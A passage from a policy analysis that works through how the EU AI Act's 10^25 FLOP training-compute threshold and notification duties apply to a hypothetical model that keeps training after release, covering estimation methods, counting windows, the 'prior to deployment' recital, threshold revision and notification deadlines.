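| Only those used in training | 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP | mid-August |
| All | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | about 12 March |

Counting only the answers used in training fits the guidelines best. Those answers contributed to M's capabilities, whatever the provider's original purpose, and the provider did not generate the unused ones as candidates for training. Answers that the provider generates for training under cover of the service would count even if unused. For example, if M writes four answers to each question and shows the user one, the other three are ordinary discarded samples. Under the test proposed by Erben and colleagues, even the used answers would count only if they had to come from the current version of M, as in Cursor's method, so stored answers that could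 train any model would be excluded.

Choosing which answers to train on can take more compute than generating the chosen answers. Suppose a judge model with 10 billion parameters reads all 30 trillion tokens that M writes in a month. This takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, twice as much as M's weight updates. The judging also selects training data, so it falls outside the exclusion for purely diagnostic work, even if the provider calls it diagnostic.

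### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers may use any sound method of estimation, and the European Commission describes two. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, and is usually shortened to a formula of six operations per parameter per token. This formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that a more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

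The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and U the share of that speed they actually reached. Suppose M's provider pre-trained it on 2,540 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip and 40 percent utilisation. The result is 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the formula gives. If utilisation was 45 percent instead, the total was 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the difference is more than the compute used in three months of M's later training.

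All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. But chips run faster at lower precision, so a provider that calculates the number of operations from chip speed has to use the peak speed for the format it trained in.

Chip time can also be misleading when different kinds of work are involved. In *RODS* (2026), an experiment in generating training data for AI agents, training and data generation each took 448 chip-hours, but generation used fewer FLOP because it didn't calculate weight changes. And if M's provider trains and serves users on the same chips, usage logs may not separate the two. Erben and colleagues generally prefer the hardware-based method for regulation, but accept that it cannot show how much compute each technique used. M's provider needs that breakdown to apply the Commission's exclusions, so it would need token counts as well.

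For 23 models with enough public information, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would therefore require both estimates and combine them. They recommend the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex. If M's hardware estimate were 1.4 times its architecture estimate, the geometric mean would be 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the harmonic mean 9.1 × 10^24. M would then cross the threshold two and a half to three months after release, depending on which mean is used. It would have crossed before release if only the hardware estimate counted.

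### The 30 percent margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. For an estimate of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value could lie between 5.5 × 10^24 and 10.1 × 10^24.

At the top of that range, M crossed the threshold on about 27 February 2026, just before its release. At the bottom, it crosses about 15 months after release if the monthly figure of 3.0 × 10^23 is right, or about 22 months after release, in December 2027, if the provider has overestimated the monthly compute by the same proportion.

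The AI Office's April 2025 draft was stricter, presuming approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5 percent. For M, an error of that size moves the crossing by only about 1.3 months. The Commission justifies the wider margin partly on the grounds that compute is difficult to estimate before training is complete. That reason is weak for M's pre-training, which had finished by release day and left logs.

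A literal reading of the margin would also let a provider report less compute than it believes it used. If M's provider believed the true total was 10.1 × 10^24 FLOP, it could report 7.8 × 10^24, because the true total would be within 30 percent of that figure. However, the margin does not raise the legal threshold, which depends on the compute actually used. Providers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties, and honest documentation would include the higher estimate.

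### Records and outside checks

The Commission expects a provider below the threshold to monitor its actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle. For M, the practical solution is a ledger with an entry for each of its about 144 updates a month. Each entry would record the starting version, the number of tokens trained on, the number generated and discarded, the chips and hours used, and whether the update was released, merged or abandoned. It would also separate text that M wrote for users from text it wrote for training, because the provider cannot easily tell the two apart later.

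Casper and colleagues want itemised reports that describe each activity, show the calculation and justify every estimate and exemption. The compute disclosure in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an idea of the format on a small scale. It covers about 61,000 chip-hours of experiments, with roughly 1,000 for failed runs, tuning and pilots in the original study. A separate item for data generation lists 3,500 chip-hours and $2,800 paid for access to closed models. A provider in that position would have to estimate the FLOPs behind the payment. The AI Office draft allowed estimates for purchased data, where the provider may not know how many samples the seller rejected.

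The EU's template for the public summary of training data requires providers to disclose whether they trained a model on user data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. A provider that discloses such training but declares no compute for using that data should expect questions.

Regulators can compare the hardware and architecture estimates with each other and with a third based on energy use. They can also check whether a model performs suspiciously well for its declared compute. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Such checks could expose a large concealed training run but could not establish whether M stood at 9.9 × 10^24 or 10.1 × 10^24 FLOP. For smaller discrepancies, employees who can safely report that figures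 are false may be more useful.

Cloud companies have better data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a cloud company works out how much compute a customer has used. The company can make a rough estimate from billing records, using the chips' peak speed, the hours rented and an assumed utilisation. It can make a more precise estimate by measuring chip activity, memory traffic and power. Both estimates are upper limits on training compute, because some of the work may have been unrelated to training.

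That limit would be of little use for M. At one trillion tokens a day, serving users takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP a month, 20 times as much as the weight updates, so the cloud company would have to separate training from inference. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to be recognisable because they use tens of thousands of chips, run steadily and have limited contact with outside networks. M's updates, by contrast, need only about 290 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation and draw on a constant supply of user data. If a classifier mislabelled just 5 percent of the serving work as training, M's apparent training compute would double.

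Researchers are also trying to identify workloads from electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) relies on simulated data, while *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip. Secure logging built into the chips could in principle give a stronger check, but Erben and colleagues say the necessary technology is not yet available. Access is also an obstacle because about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, a developer can split its work among several cloud companies, and some developers own their data centres.

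A regulator with access to M's records would do best to check the pre-training compute thoroughly once, since it makes up most of M's total and no longer changes. The regulator could then pick weeks at random and compare the ledger with the token counts and chip logs. A 10 percent error in one week of updates would shift the date M crosses the threshold by less than a day.

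## The period over which training compute is added up

Model M crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold in October 2026 only if training after its release counts. If the count stops on release day, 1 March 2026, M stays at 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP however long its provider keeps training it. The count's starting point is fairly settled, since the Commission begins a model's lifecycle with the large pre-training run. When the count ends is open to dispute, because the article that sets the threshold gives no end date and the recital that explains it refers to the time "prior to deployment".

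### The article, the recital and the guidelines

Article 51(2) counts "the cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training and does not mention release. According to recital 111, this amount includes the computation used across activities and methods meant to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

In its guidelines, the European Commission quotes the recital but does not discuss the words "prior to deployment". Its general counting rule has no cut-off date. The Commission also expects providers to monitor their compute throughout a model's lifecycle, including while people are using it, so it evidently thinks some models will cross the threshold after release.

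Erben and colleagues describe the recital as "defining" cumulative compute by the resources used before deployment. The recital's actual wording is "includes", which is weaker because, unlike a definition, it doesn't necessarily exclude what it leaves out.

### The argument for counting later training

The argument that M's training after March counts has five premises:

1. Article 51(2) covers all the computation used for a model's training, and changing M's weights after release is training.
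2. The word "includes" introduces examples, so the recital does not exclude later training.
3. M's provider trains each update before deploying it, so even this training happens "prior to deployment".
4. If the recital did set an end date, it could not override the article.
5. If the count stopped at release, a provider could release a model early and do most of the training afterwards.

Few people would deny that updating weights is training, but the lawmakers seem to have had in mind a planned run with an end. Recital 112 assumes that providers can tell before a model's training "is completed" whether it will cross the threshold, because they allocate the compute in advance. M's training has no planned end, but Article 51(2) doesn't limit "training" to runs that have one.

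A provider could read the word "includes" more narrowly, arguing that it leaves the list of methods open to new techniques but does not extend the period. On that view, the words "prior to deployment" must set a limit, or they would have no purpose. However, their purpose could be to separate the work of building a model from the work of running it. Newer models give better answers when they compute for longer before replying, and someone could call that an activity that enhances capabilities. "Prior to deployment" excludes that computation from the total. This matters a great deal for M, since serving users takes 20 times as much compute as the weight updates. On this reading, the words exclude the compute M uses to answer users, but not the compute used to train it.

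The premise about updates is harder to defend. M's provider does finish training the version of 31 August before any user reaches it, but the recital refers to the model, and the Commission insists that M is one model, which comes to market once. It would be awkward for the Commission to treat M as one model when defining its lifecycle and as a thousand separate deployments when reading the recital. The Commission could answer that the recital says "deployment" rather than the Act's defined term, "placing on the market", and that a provider can deploy the same model many times. That reading is possible, but most readers would take the deployment of a model to mean the start of its use.

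The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Case C-162/97*, which concerned EU rules on breeding cattle, that the preamble to an EU act, which contains its recitals, has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the act's provisions. So if Article 51(2) clearly counts all training, recital 111 cannot make the count stop earlier.

The judgment does not settle whether the article is that clear. The Court also observed that the passage at issue did not contradict the directive it introduced, and M's provider could likewise argue that recital 111 does not contradict the article. The article does not define "computation used for its training", and a recital may help to explain an undefined phrase without departing from it. The best answer to this argument is that a "cumulative" total normally means everything that has built up so far, and the article applies "when" that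 total passes the threshold, on whatever day that happens.

If the count stopped at release, a provider could avoid the threshold by releasing a model early and continuing to train it. Suppose M's provider had opened the model to users on 1 January 2026, after 31 days of pre-training, and continued the same run. By 28 February, the provider would have the same weights as without the early release, but the count would be 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 7.8 × 10^24. If the provider had planned a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold, the count would still be 2.7 × 10^24.

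If the count stopped at release, the Commission could still individually designate a model whose later training took it past the threshold. But designation needs a separate decision for each model, and the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider. The compute threshold was meant to work without either step. EU courts also tend to prefer interpretations that keep a rule effective, which favours counting later training.

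### Whether the Commission could fine a provider

The most serious reply is that a penalty, even a non-criminal one, needs "a clear and unambiguous legal basis". The CJEU annulled a Commission decision for this reason in *Haniel Spedition GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), where the Commission had withheld money from a contractor over a late delivery of food aid.

Suppose M's provider has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion. Relying on the words "prior to deployment", it does not notify the Commission in October and receives the maximum fine of €60 million. The provider could argue that Article 51(2) did not clearly require it to count later training, that the recital suggested it did not have to, and that the guidelines do not bind it.

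However, the Court does not require a law to spell out every detail. Case C-590/24 involved a national law that required impartiality, with a criminal penalty for breaches, but did not specify the criteria for judging impartiality. The CJEU accepted this provided that people could work out clearly enough, from the wording and the ordinary methods of interpretation, which conduct could make them liable. M's provider would struggle to claim surprise, because it could read Article 51(2) together with guidelines that had told it a year earlier to monitor compute over the whole lifecycle.

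The AI Act also expressly provides for fines and a duty to notify. The only doubt is how long training compute continues to be counted. The better reading is that later training counts, because the article has no end date and the recital makes sense without one. A fine against the first provider to rely on the recital would still be open to challenge. The Court could agree that M joined the systemic-risk class in October but still annul a penalty for the period before anyone had settled the point.

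The Commission could reduce this risk by adding a sentence on "prior to deployment" to its guidelines, which it may amend as it gains experience. California's law, by comparison, expressly counts later fine-tuning. A European technical standard might also help, but the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing last updated in October 2026 (Marcelin, 2025).

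### Four counting windows for Model M

A regulator could stop counting at release or keep counting indefinitely. It could also count only the training of the past twelve months, as many rules do with turnover or emissions, or only the training since the model was last assessed. The table applies each of these counting windows to M, assuming for the last one that the provider has assessed only the release version.

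| Counting window | Total on 31 October 2026 | Total on 28 February 2027 | Result for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of pre-training | 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP | Crosses about 11 October 2026 and stays above |
| Up to first release | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Never crosses |
| Past twelve months | 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Crosses about 11 October 2026, drops below about 7 December |
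| Since the last assessed version | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Crosses in December 2028 |

Only the count from the start of pre-training fits the Act well, because the other three windows leave out some of the computation used to train M. Those three are still worth comparing, since the Commission or the lawmakers could adopt another window later. A good window should be hard to evade, let providers predict whether their models will pass the threshold, and be related to what the model can do.

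Ending the count at first release is the most predictable choice, because the provider knows its final total on release day and can plan around it. Erben and colleagues stress how much developers value this stability, since their plans may cover several years and a change in what counts could disrupt a deployment already under way. For a model that stops training at release, this window gives the same total as the full count. But it is the easiest to evade, as the early release on 1 January shows, and it leaves out anything the model learns in use.

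With a twelve-month window, M leaves the class after eight weeks, although its provider has removed nothing from the weights and M is probably a slightly better model in December than in October. Until 30 November 2026, the window contains all of M's training, which by then totals 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. From 1 December, it loses a day of pre-training each day (8.7 × 10^22 FLOP) and gains a day of new updates (1.0 × 10^22 FLOP). The total therefore falls by 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP a day, and the excess of 5 × 10^23 FLOP over the threshold is gone in six and a half days.

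If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold, and then stopped, the model's countable compute would fall to zero within a year, although the model would be as capable as ever. One remedy would be to keep a model in the class once it has entered. Even then, a developer could stay below the threshold by spreading the training over a longer period. At 8 × 10^23 FLOP a month, the twelve-month total would never exceed 9.6 × 10^24, yet after three years the developer would have put 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP into the model.

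Such slow training would be unusual for pre-training. Erben and colleagues report that leading training runs usually last two to four months and are unlikely ever to exceed a year. A twelve-month window would therefore capture nearly every conventional run in full. It fails for old models and for models that keep training, and only the second group needs a window.

Counting from the last assessed version has a different advantage, which is that it measures how much training has happened since anyone checked the model. But it is self-defeating as a test for membership of the systemic-risk class. A provider has no duty to assess systemic risk below the threshold, so there may be no assessed version to count from. If the count then went back to the start of pre-training, M would cross the threshold in October and its provider would carry out the required assessment. That would reset the count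 to zero, and M would leave the class because its provider had complied. If the provider assessed M once a year, the count would never exceed 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The same measure would work much better as a trigger for new assessments of a model already in the class. If the provider had to reassess M each time its training compute grew 10 percent beyond that of the last assessed version, the first trigger after the crossing would come at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over three months later. The one-third rule in the April 2025 draft was also based on added compute, but it was used to determine whether the result was a new model.

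Counting compute from the start of pre-training is the hardest method to evade, because the provider can't lower the total by releasing M early or spreading its training over years. It is also fairly predictable, because M's total can only rise and the provider controls how fast. The main doubt is whether the total is a good measure of M's capabilities after years of small updates.

### A total that never falls

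Under the full count, any model will cross the threshold if its provider trains it for long enough. Critics can fairly object that classification would then depend on a model's age. M might reach 10^25 FLOP through years of routine updates on things like new product names and recent election results, without becoming more dangerous.

How soon a model crosses the threshold depends on its size. A model with 10 billion parameters, a tenth of M's, and the same amounts of data has 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP at release and adds 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP a month, so it needs more than 25 years to cross. No provider is likely to keep updating one set of weights for that long. The objection matters mainly for models that are within a factor of two or three of the threshold at release, or whose later training uses a very large amount of compute.

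Those models can cross the threshold while falling further behind the frontier. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. M's total grows by 46 percent in its first year on the market and by 32 percent in its second. If the largest model in March 2026 had ten times M's compute and the old growth rate held, the largest model a year later would have 27 to 34 times M's new total, even though M would have crossed the threshold in the meantime.

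The European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise over time, and explicitly does not tie the term to a fixed level. An ageing model that joins the class because its compute total has slowly grown therefore fits the purpose of the class poorly.

However, the mismatch does not come from the length of the counting period. A competitor's new model, trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single run in 2026, would be just as far behind the frontier as M, and it would cross the threshold under any window that includes the run. A shorter window would exempt M but still cover the competitor's model, which makes little sense if the two are equally capable. Raising the threshold would treat them alike, as would letting each provider argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act already allows.

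The Commission's rule does not support subtracting training that no longer has any effect, since it covers compute that "contributed" to a model's capabilities as well as compute that will. If M learned last spring's prices and later updates overwrote them, the compute used to learn those prices arguably no longer contributes to M's capabilities, but it did so earlier. Subtraction would also be impractical, because each update changes weights that earlier updates had already changed, so nobody can say how much of the effect of May's training remains in October's weights.

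### How much capability later training adds

The full count treats every FLOP alike, whether the provider used it in pre-training or in an update after release. That would be a good approximation if a year of small updates raised a model's abilities about as much as one large run with the same total compute. The available experiments suggest that the gain in ability per FLOP varies enormously.

For pre-training, the relationship between compute and performance is fairly regular. Erben and colleagues reproduce an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of 231 language models, in which models with more training compute were better at predicting the next token. The link is weaker for practical skills. Compute roughly predicts a model's average score over many tasks, but it poorly predicts the score on any particular one.

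A small amount of compute used after pre-training can substantially improve a model's performance. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2023) on GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned a model of 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2 percent of its original training compute, and its accuracy rose from 45 to 68 percent. A model of only 125 million parameters reached 63 percent with similar methods. Developers had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 percent. For M, 2 percent of the original compute is about 16 days of updates.

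Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI, is a more extreme case in terms of compute. Its developers collected pairs of answers, one more useful than the other, and trained the model to prefer the better one. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the approximately 4 × 10^25 FLOP used for the original training. The model's average score across a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Each five-hour update of M takes about four times as much compute as this preference training.

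These results do not mean that M will improve at the same rate for months. Both experiments taught a model something specific that it had nearly mastered, and both stopped after a short stage. The early gains from such training are likely to be the easiest. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 percent of its pre-training compute. M receives nearly that much every month. By the time M crosses the threshold, later training makes up 22 percent of its total, close to the roughly 20 percent that DeepSeek put into post-training its reasoning model R1. R1 gained a great deal in reasoning from that share, but its developers were working towards a particular ability, while M's provider is following whatever its users ask.

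Live training has produced smaller gains where companies have published figures. Cursor's modest improvements to Composer were commercially useful but hardly amounted to a new level of capability.

A network that learns from new data can lose older skills because the same weights store both, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can limit this by mixing old training data with the new, but then some of the compute goes into keeping abilities the model already had. That compute still counts towards the threshold because it updates the weights. Networks can also lose plasticity, so that they learn new tasks more slowly after long training on a succession of earlier ones. If either happened to M, it would have improved less than its compute total suggests.

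None of the experiments with Tülu, Llama or the small mathematics models compares one large run with the same compute spread over many months. A direct test could start with two copies of M's release weights. One would receive 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of further training in a single run on a broad mixture of data, and the other would receive the same amount in about a thousand successive updates from live use. Evaluators would then test both on old and new skills. If the copies scored alike, the full count would be a fair proxy for capability. If the copy with the small updates barely improved, providers would have a good argument for discounting later compute. Separating the effect of timing from the effect of the data would require a third copy, trained on the live data in one run.

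On present evidence, a fixed discount for later training would be arbitrary. A FLOP of well-targeted later training can add far more ability than a FLOP of pre-training, while a FLOP spent refreshing old knowledge may add almost none. Counting all training compute in full at least lets the provider and the regulator calculate the same number. Where compute is a poor guide to a model's capabilities, the Act has a more direct test, since Article 51(1) also covers models whose high-impact capabilities show up in technical evaluations and benchmarks.

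### Moving the threshold

If too many unremarkable models cross 10^25 FLOP, changing the threshold is the more obvious remedy. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the figure and add benchmarks and indicators, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold captures too many models, including earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator can examine only a limited number properly. At 10^26, M would start at 7.8 percent of the threshold and, at its present pace, would take more than 25 years to cross it.

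They acknowledge reasons to move the figure in either direction. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Society may also learn to cope with a given capability, for instance by using other AI models for defence, which is a reason to raise it. Much depends on what the threshold is for. If the regulator wants an early look at what is coming, it needs to see only the first models to reach a new scale, and M is of little interest. If it wants to oversee every model above a certain level of danger, M may matter as much as the first model that reached that level, and the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient.

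The Commission could tie the threshold to the frontier instead of choosing a new fixed number. One option in the study is to set it at a tenth of the largest known training run. Another is to follow the general growth trend in training compute, which would depend less on any single run. Suppose the largest known run in March 2026 used 10^26 FLOP, putting the threshold at 10^25, and the frontier then grew fourfold a year. By 11 October the threshold would be about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice M's total. M would never reach the threshold, because its compute grows by a fixed amount each month while the threshold grows exponentially.

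A moving threshold would address the complaint about ageing models better than any of the shorter windows, but it would be less predictable. M's provider could no longer tell from its own records where M stood, because the threshold would depend on what its largest competitors trained and disclosed. Erben and colleagues also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, taking into account the number of models it covers, recent gains in capability and evidence of more efficient algorithms. A model that trains continually could face a different threshold at each review.

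A higher threshold would not remove the need to decide when counting ends. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and counting stopped at release, a developer could release a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and train it to several times that amount in service. The Commission also probably could not introduce a shorter window by itself. Article 51(3) lets it amend the thresholds and supplement the indicators, but the word "cumulative" is part of the rule that lawmakers adopted, so replacing it with a twelve-month total would probably require them to amend the Act.

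The Commission has been considering a new threshold for more than a year. In July 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for providers to rebut the presumption.

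The following February, a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on an internal note seen by MLex. The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, among other items. But in April it had still not committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

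The AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contained the original figure a little over ten weeks before M crossed the threshold, so M's provider would have been unwise to plan on a higher one.

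## When the provider must notify the Commission

Under the full count, Model M passes 10^25 FLOP on about 11 October 2026, but its provider may have to notify the European Commission months earlier. The duty to notify starts either when the model passes the threshold or when the provider learns that it will. It is hard to say when a provider learns this if the model's training has no planned end.

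### The crossing and advance knowledge

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement for high-impact capabilities or after "it becomes known that it will be met". For now, a model meets that requirement by passing the compute threshold, and a parallel compute test applies to companies that heavily modify a model with high-impact capabilities.

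The two-week period after a model crosses the threshold runs even if the provider has not noticed the crossing. Whether a provider knows in advance depends on its plans and calculations. A provider that knows in February that its model will cross in October cannot wait until October to notify the Commission. Reading "or" as a choice of deadlines would mean that no provider ever had to notify early, so the words about advance knowledge would have no effect.

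Two weeks is the longest a provider may take to notify the Commission. If the provider has its compute total and calculation ready on the first day, the Commission could treat an unexplained wait until the fourteenth as delay.

### Estimating, monitoring and notifying

Under the guidelines, the provider estimates a model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks. If not, it monitors its actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's lifecycle. The Commission may require notice before training is complete if the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement.

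M's provider therefore had to estimate the model's training compute before 1 December 2025. If it had planned only the pre-training, the estimate was 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP and it did not have to notify the Commission. If it had already planned a year of training after release, the estimate was 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two-week notification period began before M had processed any tokens.

The European Commission describes the duty in similar terms on a question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Providers must notify "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". That wording fits a model still in development better than one that has been in use for seven months.

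In the notice, the provider reports the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describes how it made the estimate, including any approximations. It may also argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The provider files the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

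Rounding to two significant figures can hide whether a model has crossed the threshold if its training compute grows slowly. M's total rounds to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP from about 5 October until the end of November, so the provider would have to explain in its description of the method which side of the threshold M was on.

Erben and colleagues would ask for much more, including the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the model's architecture, the size of the dataset, the minimum and maximum planned training times and an expected completion date. They cite Meta's published account of training Llama 3 as an example of the detail they want, although it lacks full information on the dataset and the timeline. M's provider could supply most of this, but it has no maximum training time or completion date to report. The Commission would learn more from the training compute used so far,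 the monthly rate and how much it has varied, and the date M would cross the threshold at that rate.

### The planning assumption in recital 112

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, lawmakers expected early notice because training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". Early notice helps the AI Office anticipate new systemic-risk models and lets providers start talking to the office. The lawmakers considered this especially important for open-source models, because the measures needed for compliance may be harder to take after release.

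M's pre-training fits this description. A 90-day run on about 2,540 chips needs a reservation, a budget and a dataset of known size, and the provider can calculate the total compute from any of them. The later training needs only about 290 chips and uses whatever data the users generate. The provider controls the pace but may never choose a total. If it doesn't plan to end the training, it can't know the total "before the training is completed".

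Early notice is also less useful for M than the lawmakers hoped. The AI Office can no longer prepare for M's arrival on the market, though it can still prepare for M to enter the systemic-risk class. If the provider published M's weights with every update, then within hours people would have copies of the version that crossed the threshold.

The planning assumption still partly holds. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 290 chips cost about $420,000 a month, so somebody has to approve the spending even if nobody has written a training plan or set a target. Chip leases and budget papers may therefore show when the provider committed to that much compute.

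### When developers know their total

Erben and colleagues tried to work out when a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold. They divided a conventional project into six stages, but noted that companies differ and disclose little about their planning.

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | The most it could use, with very high uncertainty |
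| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Rough model size and quantity of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Estimates based on experiments |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Typically after 2 to 6 months | The final total |

The paper favours notice when the developer commits its resources, because by then the developer's estimate is reliable but it has not yet used most of the compute. Outsiders know little about these schedules, and the paper's timings for this stage vary. The detailed analysis puts it days to two weeks before training. The summary says developers know one to three weeks before training, but recommends a first notice when they settle the allocation, typically three to four weeks before.

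The summary also recommends tiered notices. The developer would send a first notice when it has allocated the compute, a fuller one when training is complete, and another when the model is final. M's provider would have no date for either of the later notices. It could instead send an update after a fixed increase in compute, or twice a year.

Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training makes the idea of a separate training run increasingly ambiguous and has no single moment when the provider commits to training. They suggest that the provider notify the Commission when it commits to a training regime that it projects will exceed the threshold "within a defined time-frame", but they do not specify how long that period should be.

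Some limit is necessary, because a provider that intends to train a small model indefinitely could calculate that it will cross the threshold in 25 years, and a notice about that would be useless. For M, at its steady pace, a twelve-month period would require notice at release, 7.3 months before the crossing. With a six-month period the two weeks would start on about 11 April, and with a three-month period on about 11 July. A period of three to six months seems reasonable, because it would give the Commission about as much warning as it gets from a conventional run, where the developer notifies it shortly before starting two to six months of training.

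### Model M's deadline under three plans

Suppose that on 1 February 2026 M's provider approves a full year of later training, while pre-training is still under way and has used only about 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to the planned 7.8 × 10^24 gives 1.14 × 10^25, so the provider knows that M will cross the 10^25 threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 February, two weeks before release and almost eight months before the crossing.

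If the provider instead budgets quarterly, its March to May budget takes M to 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP and its June to August budget takes M to 9.6 × 10^24. On 15 August it approves the September to November budget, which will take M to 1.05 × 10^25, so it must notify the Commission by 29 August.

This deadline depends on treating each budget separately, and the Commission might not do so. By May the provider has trained M at a constant pace for a whole quarter and doesn't intend to stop, so it could reasonably foresee the crossing before it has a budget that covers October. If only approved budgets counted, a provider could delay its notice by approving money in smaller amounts. A year's lease on the chips, or a product plan that includes updates through the winter, would be good evidence that the provider knew earlier.

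In the third case, the provider has no training plan, and the amount of training depends on how much the model is used. If only actually crossing the threshold counts, the two-week notification period runs from 11 October to 25 October.

| Facts | Two weeks start | Two weeks end | M's total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of training approved | 1 February | 15 February | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
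| September to November budget approved | 15 August | 29 August | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| No plan, only the crossing counts | 11 October | 25 October | 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP |

The October date is probably too late. The Commission expects providers to monitor expected compute as well as actual compute, and the provider can easily forecast M's compute from its records. On 31 August, M is 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP short of the threshold. It would cross in about 80 days at half its usual pace, or in 27 days at one and a half times its usual pace. The provider cannot give the exact date, but under Article 52(1) it needs to know only that the model will meet the requirement. Unless it means to stop training, it knows this by the end of August, and on the guidelines' looser test it probably knew in July.

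All the dates in the table fall on a weekend. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluating models and fining their providers, starts time limits under the AI Act on the next working day. This moves the last two deadlines to Monday 31 August and Monday 26 October. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, too late for the February deadline. The EU's general rules on time limits would still extend the February deadline from Sunday to Monday 16 February.

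It is unclear whether the new regulation applies to notices. Its opening article limits it to evaluations and proceedings for fines, but its article on time limits refers to the AI Act in general. A provider gains little by arguing the question, since it must notify the Commission without delay anyway.

### What counts as knowing

A forecast can be too uncertain to count as knowledge, and the Commission allows a margin of error of up to 30 percent in compute estimates. Suppose the provider's forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent. Its forecast of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the end of August then implies a 34 percent chance that the true total will be above the threshold. The chance is 68 percent for its end-of-November forecast of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and 89 percent for the 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP in its yearly plan.

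Whether 68 percent is enough depends on which wording is used. Few people would say they "know" something that has a one in three chance of being false, but it does fit the guidelines' phrase "reasonably likely". Erben and colleagues use the phrase "reasonable certainty" and ask for clear standards on what it means. The guidelines suggest a workable answer. Before pre-training, the provider compares its estimated value with the threshold, not the top or bottom of its range. By the same rule, M's provider should notify the Commission when its best forecast is above 10^25 FLOP, even though the forecast may be wrong.

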